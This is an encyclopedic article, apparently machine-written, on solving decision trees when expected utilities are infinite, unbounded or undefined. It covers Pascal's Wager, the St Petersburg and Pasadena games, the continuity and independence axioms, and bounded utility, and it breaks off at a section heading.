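# Decision trees with infinite, unbounded or undefined values

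## How a decision tree is solved, and what an infinite branch does to the sum

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision that unfolds in stages. It starts at a choice point, where the decision-maker takes one of several branches. Some branches lead to chance points, where luck determines what happens next and each branch has a probability. Every path ends in an outcome. Solving a tree means finding the best branch at each choice point. The usual method comes from expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice among prospects (assignments of probabilities to outcomes, also called gambles or lotteries). The decision-maker gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total.

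The method works as long as the numbers are finite and the sum converges, which is not true of every tree. Any chance of eternal bliss seems to be worth more than any finite amount. A game can offer prizes that double without end. There may also be outcomes that nobody can put a number on. Such problems are as old as decision theory, and Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for wagering on God was one of the theory's first statements. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, divide the responses since then into a "strict finitist" strategy of banning infinities from the theory and an "open arms" strategy of admitting them and looking for better mathematics.

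### Folding back a finite tree

Take a tree with two options at the start. Option A gives 50 for sure. Option B gives 60 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it leads to a second choice, between 20 and 10.

```
First choice
├── A: 50
└── B: chance point
    ├── probability 0.9: 60
    └── probability 0.1: second choice
        ├── 20
        └── 10
```

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the decision-maker values each outcome, so 50 need not mean 50 dollars. On the utility scale, she ranks finite gambles by their probability-weighted averages. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares changing the utility scale to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

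Folding back means working from the ends of the tree towards its start. At the second choice the decision-maker would take 20 over 10, so a plain 20 can stand in for that whole part of the tree. The chance point is then worth its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability:

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 54 + 2 = 56

Since 56 is more than 50, she takes B. The same two steps solve a finite tree of any size: a choice point gets the value of its best branch, and a chance point gets the average value of its branches, weighted by their probabilities.

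### Infinity at the end of a branch

If the 20 becomes plus infinity, the calculation needs two new rules of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives them: infinity plus any real number is infinity, and infinity times any positive real number is infinity. By convention, infinity times zero is zero. At the second choice, the infinite branch is better than the one worth 10. The value of the chance point becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞, so B is better than A.

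It would beat A even if A gave 50 million, or if the chance of reaching the second choice were one in a billion instead of one in ten, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. Any probability above zero gives the same result, so the arithmetic erases the difference between a long shot and a good bet. A 0.9 chance of the infinite outcome has the same expected utility as a 0.1 chance. Jackson and Rogers (2019) use this pair of chances to argue that something has gone wrong with the arithmetic, since the 0.9 chance is plainly better.

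Finite differences between options vanish too. Chen and Rubio compare three flips of a fair coin, all of which give infinite utility on heads. On tails, one gives 0, one gives 10,000, and one gives −10,000. The flip that gives 10,000 on tails has statewise dominance over the other two, meaning that it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. That is a very strong reason to choose it. Yet each flip's expected utility is half of infinity plus a finite amount, which is infinity, so a person who goes by expected utility will be indifferent among all three.

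Minus infinity mostly mirrors this, except that the decision-maker can avoid it when a finite alternative is available. If minus infinity replaces the 20, the decision-maker can take the 10 instead, and option B folds back to 54 + 1 = 55, still ahead of A. An infinitely bad outcome makes the whole option infinitely bad only where chance can lead to it. If the 0.1 branch runs straight to minus infinity, with no second choice on the way, option B is worth minus infinity, and would be at any smaller positive probability.

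In the final case, option B has both infinities on its chance branches: 60 with probability 0.9, +∞ with probability 0.05, and −∞ with probability 0.05. The sum is 54 + ∞ − ∞, which has no value. Assigning a value c to ∞ − ∞ would break the ordinary laws of addition. Adding 1 to the first infinity changes nothing, so c + 1 = c, which no finite number satisfies. Reversing both signs gives the same two terms in a different order, so −c = c, which neither infinity satisfies.

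The loss matters because some gambles of this form are easy to rank. Chen and Rubio imagine a coin that brings infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails. A coin biased nine to one towards heads is obviously preferable to one with the opposite bias, but expected utility theory can't rank the two because neither gamble has an expected utility.

### An outcome of unknown value

Suppose instead that nobody can say what the improbable outcome is worth. The 0.1 branch of option B leads directly to an outcome of value x, which could be anywhere between minus infinity and plus infinity. Option B is then worth 54 + 0.1x. If x is −40, B ties with A at 50. If x is 20, the total is 56, as before. Any total T is possible, because x could be 10(T − 54). So the tree doesn't determine how good option B is, even though B has a 0.9 probability of an outcome worth 60.

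Making the branch less likely doesn't solve this problem. At one chance in a million, x has to be about minus ten million to bring B down to A's value, but an x with no limits can be that low. Adding a second choice does solve it. If x replaces the 20 and the decision-maker can still choose the 10 instead, option B folds back to at least 55, so it is better than A for every value of x.

A decision-maker may also know a value only partially. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, suggest that a decision-maker may assign a range of utilities to an outcome, and that the range for salvation might run from some large finite number up to infinity. A lower bound that high can be enough to settle a choice, but a range with no lower or upper bound can't settle one by itself, and decision theorists have proposed competing rules for that case.

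### Pascal's Wager

Pascal's argument survives in the *Pensées*, his unfinished collection of notes. Sirmond and Chillingworth had published closely similar arguments a few years earlier, in 1637 and 1638, but Pascal's version is explicitly about probabilities and payoffs, and the philosopher Ian Hacking called it "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". Pascal argued that a person who can't tell whether God exists ought to "wager" for God, which on most readings means either believing or taking up a way of life that fosters belief. He did not try to prove that God exists.

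The Wager's tree has one choice point with two branches, and each branch leads to a chance point where God exists with probability p. The utilities f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite, and their exact values don't matter.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | +∞ | f₁ | +∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

If p is positive, p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ is infinite, while the total for wagering against God is finite. Anyone with a positive p who maximises expected utility must therefore wager for God, however improbable she thinks God is. If her p is 0, the infinite term drops out, and she compares f₁ with f₃, the values of the two ways of living in a world without God.

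Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants the premises that many critics have attacked (the infinite reward, the positive probability and the rule of maximising expected utility) but denies that the conclusion follows. Building on earlier points by Duff and Jeffrey, he adds a third branch to the tree, a "mixed strategy" of tossing a fair coin and wagering for God on heads and against God on tails. Its expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus half of a finite value, which is still infinite, so Pascal's premises don't favour the outright wager over the coin toss. The same is true if the choice depends on a die or a lottery ticket instead.

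Hájek adds that a person who goes for a beer instead of thinking about the Wager still has some small chance of ending up as a believer, and so does a person who takes up devil worship. Many philosophers hold that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. If so, every action has infinite expected utility, all choices tie, and practical reasoning is useless. Hájek takes this to refute the use of such infinite utilities in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a reader who gives Pascal's premises one chance in a billion of being true has an infinite term in her sums, so her options tie as well.

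Schlesinger offers a natural repair, which is to break the tie by probability: among options with infinite expected utility, choose the one with the best chance of the prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible but observes that Pascal never stated it, so it makes a new argument rather than rescuing the old one. Jackson and Rogers think that the objection exposes a formal defect of the Wager, not a substantive one. If a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance, then infinity times 0.9 should exceed infinity times 0.1, and some number systems and lexical rankings give this result. But the repair creates a theological difficulty. Pascal held that adding one to infinity makes no difference, and Hájek reads him as taking salvation to be the best thing possible. It would be odd for an infinite value to shrink when halved but not grow when something is added to it. Jackson and Rogers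 would rather give up the claim that nothing could be better than salvation, which seems the right choice if one cares more about the decision theory than about Pascal.

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the original argument. On his view, a coin-tosser who gets tails is back where she started, so whatever made it rational to toss once makes it rational to toss again. A fair coin eventually lands heads with probability 1, so she ends up wagering for God. Robertson replied with a series of dice with more and more sides: four on the first roll, nine on the second, and (n + 1)² on the nth. She wagers for God if any die shows 1. The chance that none does is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × ..., which converges to ½, so she has an even chance of never wagering. Easwaran and Monton answered that she could fit the whole series into a moment and then start over, and they proved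 that with uncountably many rolls the probability of wagering returns to 1. They concede that nobody could physically do this. Even with this idealisation, the argument concerns only where a coin-tosser ends up. It doesn't answer Hájek's complaint that the outright wager has no greater expected utility than the toss.

The other classic difficulty is that there are other possible gods, who add columns to the table. Pascal considered one God, and Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. An especially awkward rival is the "perverse master" that Martin described in 1983, a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't (mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*). Suppose a god of this sort exists with probability q and also punishes Pascal's wagerers. If he rewards abstainers infinitely and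 punishes wagerers only finitely, wagering and abstaining both have infinite expected utility. If his punishment is infinite too, the total for wagering contains p × ∞ − q × ∞ and is undefined, while the total for abstaining is infinite. Abstaining still doesn't win, because an infinite expectation does not exceed an undefined one. As Hájek and Jackson note about a different case, an inequality with nothing on one side doesn't hold.

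Such a god may be far less likely than Pascal's. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than his rivals, and so more probable. When the only infinite values are rewards, Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule can use that difference in probability to choose between bets. Expected value alone can't, because p × ∞ and q × ∞ are equal whenever both probabilities are positive.

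### Why the standard axioms exclude infinite outcomes

These puzzles don't arise in orthodox decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, then there are utilities for the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Two of the axioms are that she can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and that if she likes one at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third (transitivity). Under continuity, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how she ranks them.

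An infinite outcome violates continuity, and Hájek and Jackson give a simple case. Let A be salvation, B one dollar and C nothing, with utilities ∞, 1 and 0. Imagine a dial that sets the probability p of getting salvation rather than nothing. Continuity implies that some setting is worth exactly one dollar. But:

- at every p above zero, the gamble is worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 0 = ∞, which is more than 1;
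- at p = 0, it is worth 0, which is less than 1.

The value jumps from infinity to zero at the last turn of the dial and never passes through 1.

Give salvation a finite utility N instead, as large as you please, and the setting p = 1/N works. At N = 1,000,000,000,000 the dial has to come down to one in a trillion, but it gets there. That is why continuity permits unbounded utility, where every outcome has a finite value but no finite number exceeds them all. Each outcome has its own matching probability, and it doesn't matter that these probabilities have no smallest member. (This holds for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A gamble over infinitely many can have an infinite expected utility of its own, and then the dial fails again.)

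Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal could have made do with a finite reward. His audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. If that is one in a billion, and wagering means giving up at most 100 units of worldly happiness, a salvation more than 100 billion units better than the alternative is enough to persuade everyone who gives God a positive probability. A finite reward also preserves continuity, and it makes wagering outright better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, since a smaller chance of a finite reward is worth less.

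Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, doubts that rationality requires continuity. He describes a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. She prefers a few weeks of life to immediate death, but would choose the operation at any positive chance of success. That preference violates the continuity axiom, and Lehmann sees no reason to call it irrational. His example is persuasive when the chance is one in a hundred, and maybe one in ten thousand, but accepting those odds doesn't violate continuity. The patient violates it only if she would accept every positive chance, however small, and the example is less clearly persuasive at one in a trillion.

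Infinite outcomes also conflict with the independence axiom. Everyone prefers 10,000 to nothing, but if each is mixed half and half with an infinite prize, the arithmetic above turns the preference into indifference, which the axiom forbids. Lehmann defends this too, arguing that a person who enters a lottery for a holiday in Hawaii might not care whether the losers get a free magazine. That may be so, but the indifference creates a problem for folding back. If a coin flip brings the infinite prize on heads and a choice between 10,000 and nothing on tails, then before the flip, a plan to take nothing on tails has the same expected utility as a plan to take the 10,000. After tails, nobody would stick to the first plan. Comparing whole plans by expected utility therefore no longer rules out a choice that folding back would reject.

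### Four different troubles

The sum can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse, partly because the word "infinite" is used to describe most of them.

| Trouble | What stands at the ends of the tree | What happens to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite outcome | A single outcome is better, or worse, than any finite amount, as in Pascal's Wager | It is infinite at every positive probability |
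| Infinite expectation from finite payoffs | Every payoff is finite, but they grow without limit, as in the St Petersburg game | It grows past every finite number |
| Undefined expectation | The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, as in the Pasadena game | It has no total that is independent of the order of adding |
| Indeterminate outcome | Some outcome has no single value, finite or infinite | It has a missing term |

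An infinite outcome doesn't require unbounded finite ones. The economist Robert Aumann rejected unbounded utility because it implies that for any probability, however small, some prize is so good that a gamble on it beats a long and happy life. Lehmann replies that a long and happy life might itself have infinite utility, with nothing better than it, in which case no such prize exists. The St Petersburg game has unbounded prizes, but each of them is finite, so a ban on infinite outcomes would rule out Pascal's argument but not this game.

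An expectation can be undefined even when every payoff and probability is known. With an indeterminate outcome, the problem arises before the sum is taken, because the outcome has no value to include in it. This also differs from ordinary ignorance. A decision-maker who doesn't know x, but has probabilities for the values it might take, can put another chance point at the end of the branch and try to fold back from there. She can't do this when the outcome has no value, because there is no unknown value to assign probabilities to.

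## Finite payoffs whose expected value is infinite or undefined

Expected utility can be infinite or undefined even when every outcome is a finite prize or penalty. This can happen when a chance point has infinitely many branches, because a sum of infinitely many finite terms may not converge.

### The St Petersburg game

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ. She therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on:

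1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

The sum grows past every finite number. A player who maximises expected value should therefore give up any finite amount to play once, although she has a three in four chance of winning 4 or less and only a one in 512 chance of winning more than 1,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. In Bernoulli's version, A rolls a die until a six comes up, and pays B 1 coin if that happens on the first roll, 2 coins on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" but didn't work out the sums. The prize doubles with each roll while its probability falls by only a sixth, so each term in the expected value is 5/3 of the one before. Bernoulli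 concluded that B would have to pay "an infinite sum and even more than infinity".

In a letter of 1728, Cramér replaced the die with a coin and proposed a solution. He wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people by the use they can make of it, and that 20 million coins were worth no more to him than 10 million. His game pays 1, 2, 4 and so on. If coins beyond the first 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) add no value, the game is worth 13 coins, because each of the first 25 results adds half a coin to the sum and all the later ones together add another half. Cramér knew that a flat ceiling would be controversial, so he also tried valuing money by the square root of its quantity, which makes the game worth about 2.9 coins.

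Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, used the logarithm instead of the square root in a 1738 paper. The game is named after St Petersburg, where the Academy of Sciences published the paper in its journal.

These curves solve the problem only for the prizes that the Bernoullis and Cramér considered. Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. Suppose the value of money is its natural logarithm, and the prize is e to the power 2ⁿ coins if heads first appears on toss n. The prize is then about 7 coins for heads on the first toss, 55 on the second, 2,981 on the third and nearly 9 million on the fourth, but its value is only 2ⁿ, as in the original game. Large enough prizes recreate the problem for any way of valuing money that has no upper limit. Modern versions of the game therefore state the prizes directly in utility, as do the games below.

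### Better than anything it can pay

*Perplexing expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2006), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an argument, without using the infinite sum, that the game is worth more than any finite amount. Suppose the bank calls the game off and pays nothing if heads hasn't appeared by the tenth toss. This truncated game is a finite gamble with an expected utility of 10. If the bank waits until the thousandth toss, the expected utility is 1,000. The full game pays at least as much as either truncated game in every state, and more if heads comes late, so it is better than both. For any finite amount, some truncated game is worth more than that amount, and the full game is better than that truncated game.

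The argument uses only dominance and expected utility for finite gambles, and most people who dislike the conclusion accept both. But the conclusion is strange, because every prize is finite and so the game is better than anything the player can win. Joyce calls this absurd for bettors who care about wagers only as a way to increase their fortunes. An infinite price would be too high, as Russell and Isaacs point out, so no price is exactly right. Someone who already has a good worth more than every finite amount would be foolish to swap it for a game that is certain to pay a finite amount.

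Continuity therefore fails when the prospects being compared include the game. More generally, *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) states that continuity can't hold for all prospects if utility is unbounded and a stochastically dominant prospect is always better.

### Doubling the prizes

Doubling every prize turns the sum into 2 + 2 + 2 + ..., which is still infinite. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" game instead adds 1 to every prize, and its expected utility is also infinite. Either change makes the game better in every state, yet a player who goes by expected utility is indifferent among all three games. Infinite outcomes produced the same fault, but here every prize is finite.

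A ban on dominated options would break those ties, but it would no longer apply if one prize in the Petrograd game were changed. Suppose that when the first heads comes on the hundredth toss, the altered game pays 1 less than the St. Petersburg game. The altered game then doesn't dominate the St. Petersburg game, though it still pays more unless an event with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ occurs. It is hard to believe that such an unlikely exception makes the two games equally good or impossible to compare.

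The doubled game also sits inside the original one. If the first toss is heads, the player wins 2. If it is tails, she is at the start of a St Petersburg game with every prize doubled. Suppose the original game has a value V and doubling the prizes doubles the value. Then

V = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2V = 1 + V,

which is not true of any finite number.

### The Pasadena game

Each extra term in the St Petersburg game's expected value increases the sum. In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) changed this by alternating prizes with penalties. In their Pasadena game, someone again flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

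| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

In the order of the tosses, the products 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... add up to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, give another order for the same terms, with two positive terms before each negative one:

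(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + ...

This adds up to 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. We can show this by writing the original series above a copy with each term halved and gaps between the terms, then adding the columns.

| | | | | | | | | | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 | 1/7 | −1/8 | ln 2 |
| Half of it | | 1/2 | | −1/4 | | 1/6 | | −1/8 | 0.5 ln 2 |
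| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/7 | −1/4 | 1.5 ln 2 |

Apart from the zeros, the bottom row contains exactly the terms of the top row, in Lauwers and Vallentyne's order.

Other orders give other totals because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. Suppose somebody wants a total of 1.5. She adds positive terms until she passes it, which happens at 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. She subtracts 1/2 and drops to 1.03. The next five positive terms, from 1/7 to 1/15, bring her up to 1.52, and then she subtracts 1/4. She can continue forever because neither the positive nor the negative terms run out, and she eventually uses every term. The terms shrink towards zero, so she misses 1.5 by less and less. The method works for any target. If she raises the target by 1 after each negative term, the total goes to infinity.

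Mathematicians call a series of this kind conditionally convergent, and Riemann proved that reordering its terms can give it any total. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + ... adds up to 2/3 in every order because it is absolutely convergent, meaning that its sum is still finite (2) when every minus sign becomes a plus sign. Sprenger and Heesen explain in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that the standard definition of an expectation requires absolute convergence. By that definition, the Pasadena game has no expectation.

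Nover and Hájek illustrate the problem with a pack of cards. Each card states the payoff for one result, starting with a payoff of 2 if the first heads is on toss 1. Somebody drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is the same, because each result still has the same payoff, but a person who adds up the cards from the top may now get a different total.

Truncation doesn't help either. If the bank ends the game after one toss, its expected utility is 1. After two tosses it is 1/2, after three 5/6, and after four 7/12. These values converge to ln 2, but unlike those of the truncated St Petersburg games, they don't bound the value of the full game. Play beyond any cut-off adds penalties as well as prizes, so neither the full game nor any truncated version dominates the other.

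### One unit more in every state

Nover and Hájek's Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, so its payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 and so on. Anyone choosing between the two should take Altadena. Comparing expected utilities can't justify this choice, because neither game has an expected utility.

Colyvan (2006) concludes in *No expectations* that decision theory needs dominance as a separate rule, alongside maximising expected utility. Dominance settles this choice. It doesn't determine whether the Pasadena game is better than nothing, or better than a sure 1, since the game sometimes pays more than these and sometimes less.

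If the terms of both games are added in the same order, whatever that order is, Altadena comes out exactly 1 ahead, because the extra terms 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... are absolutely convergent. Expected utility theory can't capture this advantage because it values each option separately before comparing them. Colyvan's later theory of relative expectations does capture it, by comparing the payoffs state by state.

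### Whether the order of the tosses is special

A natural response is to sum the terms in the order in which the coin produces its results. Baker (2007) defends a view of this kind in *Putting Expectations In Order*. He argues that standard decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts about the Pasadena game, rather than none, and that the theory should be sensitive to order.

Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged, and replacing the coin with a dart strengthens their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dart thrown at a line, which has a 1/2 chance of hitting the first half, a 1/4 chance of hitting the next quarter, and so on. If each stretch of the line carries the corresponding Pasadena payoff, a single throw offers every payoff at its old probability, and there are no tosses to put in order. Someone who thinks that only the payoffs and their probabilities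 matter has to value the dart game and the coin game alike, so she can't appeal to the order of the tosses in either.

Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that order sometimes does matter. They imagine a person who lives forever and whose days are worth 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and so on. In the order she lives them, the total rises without limit. Rearranging the same values as 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, ... makes the total fall without limit. Lauwers and Vallentyne dismiss the rearrangement because nobody can live through Monday and Wednesday without living through Tuesday. This seems right for a life, but it doesn't carry over easily to a gamble, because the Pasadena player receives one payoff without passing through the others. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore look for structure in the probabilities and payoffs of a gamble.

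Baker concedes that fixing the order of the terms doesn't solve every case. His example is the alternating St Petersburg game, in which the payoffs double as before but change sign each time. In Goodsell's version they are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, they become −1, 1, −1, 1, ..., so adding them in the order of the tosses gives a running total that alternates forever between −1 and 0. No other order makes the total converge to a finite number, because every new term changes it by 1. Baker regards this game, not Pasadena, as the genuine paradox.

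### What the axioms leave open

Where the sums don't determine a value, the standard axioms behind expected utility don't either. Terrence Fine proved in 2008 that these axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, according to *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008). A person could value Pasadena at 1,000, Altadena at −5 and St Petersburg at 3 without violating any of the axioms.

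This is roughly because independence and continuity concern mixtures of a few prospects at a time. They fix the value of a gamble that can be built from sure outcomes in finitely many steps. A Pasadena game can't be built that way, so they don't fix its value. Fine's result doesn't contradict the truncation argument, which showed that the St Petersburg game is better than any finite amount. That argument relied on dominance, which these axioms don't guarantee for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

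Hájek and Nover read the result as a *reductio* of the standard theory rather than as permission to value the games however one likes. A theory that lets a person prefer Pasadena to Altadena has left something out, they argue, and they call for new axioms. They had already resisted the suggestion, which they attribute to Colyvan, that the question of whether to play Pasadena is "ill-posed"; they think it is a proper question that the present axioms leave open. They are surely right about Altadena, but it is less obvious that the Pasadena game must have a correct price for a new axiom to identify.

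Goodsell has since proposed axioms that do supply a price. Under these axioms, the ranking of two prospects stays the same if every outcome in both is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor, and it reverses if every outcome changes sign. These principles are theorems wherever expected utilities exist, and Goodsell extends them to prospects that have none. He proves that the extension is consistent with independence and stochastic dominance but doesn't follow from them.

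The alternating St Petersburg game shows how much follows from the axioms. The game pays −2 if the first toss lands heads. If it lands tails, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2.

1. Suppose the game is better than a sure −1/2.
2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1.
3. By independence, a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the multiplied game is worse than a half chance of −2 and a half chance of 1. That second gamble is worth −1/2.
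4. But the half-and-half gamble with the multiplied game in it simply is the original game, which is therefore worse than −1/2. This contradicts the supposition.

Supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so Goodsell concludes that it is worth exactly −1/2. With a further axiom about limits, he also shows that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2. This is the total when the terms are added in the order of the tosses, and it is also the game's "weak expectation", the value that average winnings tend to be near over many plays. But Goodsell doesn't assume in his proof that any order is special.

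The last step depends on the completeness axiom, because the contradictions show only that the alternating game is neither better nor worse than −1/2. Someone who thinks that some gambles are incomparable can accept the symmetry axioms and still refuse to assign the game a value. This is a serious gap in the argument for −1/2, since these games are among the most plausible candidates for incomparability.

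### How one branch affects the whole tree

These games matter more because they also cause trouble for people who never play them. In one tree, for example, option A gives 50 for sure, and option B usually gives 60 but has a small chance of leading to a Pasadena game.

```
First choice
├── A: 50
└── B: chance point
    ├── probability 0.9: 60
    └── probability 0.1: Pasadena game
```

The sum for B is 54 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...). Multiplying the series by 0.1 shrinks every term, but the positive terms still add up to infinity and the negative terms to negative infinity. Reordering can therefore still produce any total, so B has no expected utility. The same is true if 0.1 is replaced by any other probability above zero, however small. Any larger gamble that has B as a branch also has no expected utility, and so on back towards the start of the tree.

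A St Petersburg branch also spreads back through the tree, but it makes every earlier value infinite instead of undefined. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying about the size of his bank. Hájek and Smithson reply that the player's expected utility is infinite unless she gives a probability of exactly zero to the offer being genuine. If one branch leads to a St Petersburg game and another makes the decision-maker the bank in such a game, the total contains ∞ − ∞ and is undefined.

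As before, a second choice can let the decision-maker make her first choice even though she can't finish folding back the tree. If she can take 10 instead of playing the Pasadena game, she has reason to prefer B to A, although she can't say whether the game is better than 10.

Independence also helps compare B with an option C that is the same except that it has 70 in place of 60. Neither has an expected utility, but each mixes a sure outcome with the same Pasadena game in the same proportion. Since 70 is better than 60, independence ranks C above B.

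It can't rank B against A, but it does show that B is better if and only if the Pasadena game is better than a sure loss of 40. This is because B would tie with A if a sure −40 replaced the game, as in the tree with an outcome of unknown value. Most people would say that the game is better than the sure loss, because the player loses more than 40 only once in 768 plays on average. But dominance can't establish this as long as such losses are possible, and by Fine's result, neither can the standard axioms.

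## Putting a limit on utility

A small chance of a Pasadena game leaves a whole decision tree without an expected utility, and a small chance of a St Petersburg game makes the tree's value infinite. The oldest remedy is to assume that utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility is above one fixed number or below another. This rules out both games, because they require prizes whose utilities grow without limit in size. The assumption is attractive because expected utility theory then needs no other repair. Every prospect has a finite expected utility, so a decision-maker can rank any two prospects, and continuity and independence always hold.

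### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Menger's larger prizes give the game infinite expected utility under any utility curve that rises without limit, including Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm. For every n, such a curve eventually passes 2ⁿ, so the prize for a first heads on toss n can be made large enough to have a utility of at least 2ⁿ, though a flatter curve requires a larger prize. The probability of winning that prize is 1/2ⁿ, so it adds at least 1 to the expected utility. Since this is true for every n, the total is infinite.

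| Utility of x coins | Prize with a utility of 2ⁿ | Prize for heads on toss 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ⁿ | 32 |
| Square root of x | 4ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Base-10 logarithm of x | 10 to the power 2ⁿ | 10³² |

Menger concluded that utility must be bounded. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claims that mathematical errors invalidate this conclusion and that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility remains tenable. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger's proof is valid if one compares the game with an arbitrarily large sum of money.

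A finite example suggests that Varma is right. Suppose a woman owns ten billion coins and values wealth by its base-10 logarithm, so her fortune has a utility of 10. She can swap it for a game in which a fair coin is tossed up to ten times. If heads first appears on toss n, she receives 10 to the power 2ⁿ coins, and if heads never appears, she receives 1 coin. Each of the ten possible prizes for heads adds 1 to the expected utility, and the single coin adds nothing, so the game's expected utility is also 10. She should therefore be indifferent between keeping her fortune and playing, although about three times in four the game would leave her with 10,000 coins or less. An eleventh toss would raise the expected utility to 11, and she should then prefer the game. For a larger fortune, a longer game has the same effect, and none of these comparisons involves an infinite sum.

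### The capped game

If the St Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ as before, but no prize can have a utility above 2ᴷ, the expected utility is K + 1. The first K possible results add 1 each. All later results have the maximum utility, 2ᴷ, and a combined probability of 1/2ᴷ, so together they add 1 more.

With K = 30, the ceiling is 1,073,741,824 and the game is worth 31. Raising the ceiling to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, increases the game's value to only 101. Cramér got his estimate of 13 coins from the same calculation with slightly different prizes.

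The value of this game depends unusually little on the height of the ceiling. In other games, a ceiling still guarantees a finite value, but that value can be very large. If the prizes are 4ⁿ instead, the terms of the sum are 2, 4, 8 and so on until the prizes reach the ceiling. A ceiling of 2³⁰ then makes the game worth 98,302, and a ceiling of 2¹⁰⁰ makes it worth more than three thousand trillion.

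If all utilities lie between −L and L, the sum for every prospect is absolutely convergent, because the absolute values of its terms add up to at most L. The sum therefore has the same total in every order, but that total can depend on where the two limits lie. With limits of 1,000 in both directions, the Pasadena game is worth about 0.69, close to the total in the order of the tosses. If the limit on gains is a million and the limit on losses stays at 1,000, the game is worth about 0.96.

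Utility can also have a limit that it approaches but never reaches, unlike Cramér's flat ceiling. Suppose real numbers v rank the sure outcomes from worst to best. Replacing each v with v/(1 + |v|) keeps them in the same order but puts them all between −1 and 1. A v of 9 becomes 0.9, 99 becomes 0.99, and 999 becomes 0.999. Larger prizes still always have higher utility, so a game with larger prizes in every state has a higher expected utility. The doubled St Petersburg game is therefore better than the original, and Altadena is better than Pasadena.

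The new scale changes the attitude to risk. On the old scale, an even chance of 99 or nothing is worth 49.5, far more than a sure 9. On the new scale, the gamble is worth 0.495, less than the sure 9, which is worth 0.9.

### Why Savage's axioms imply a limit

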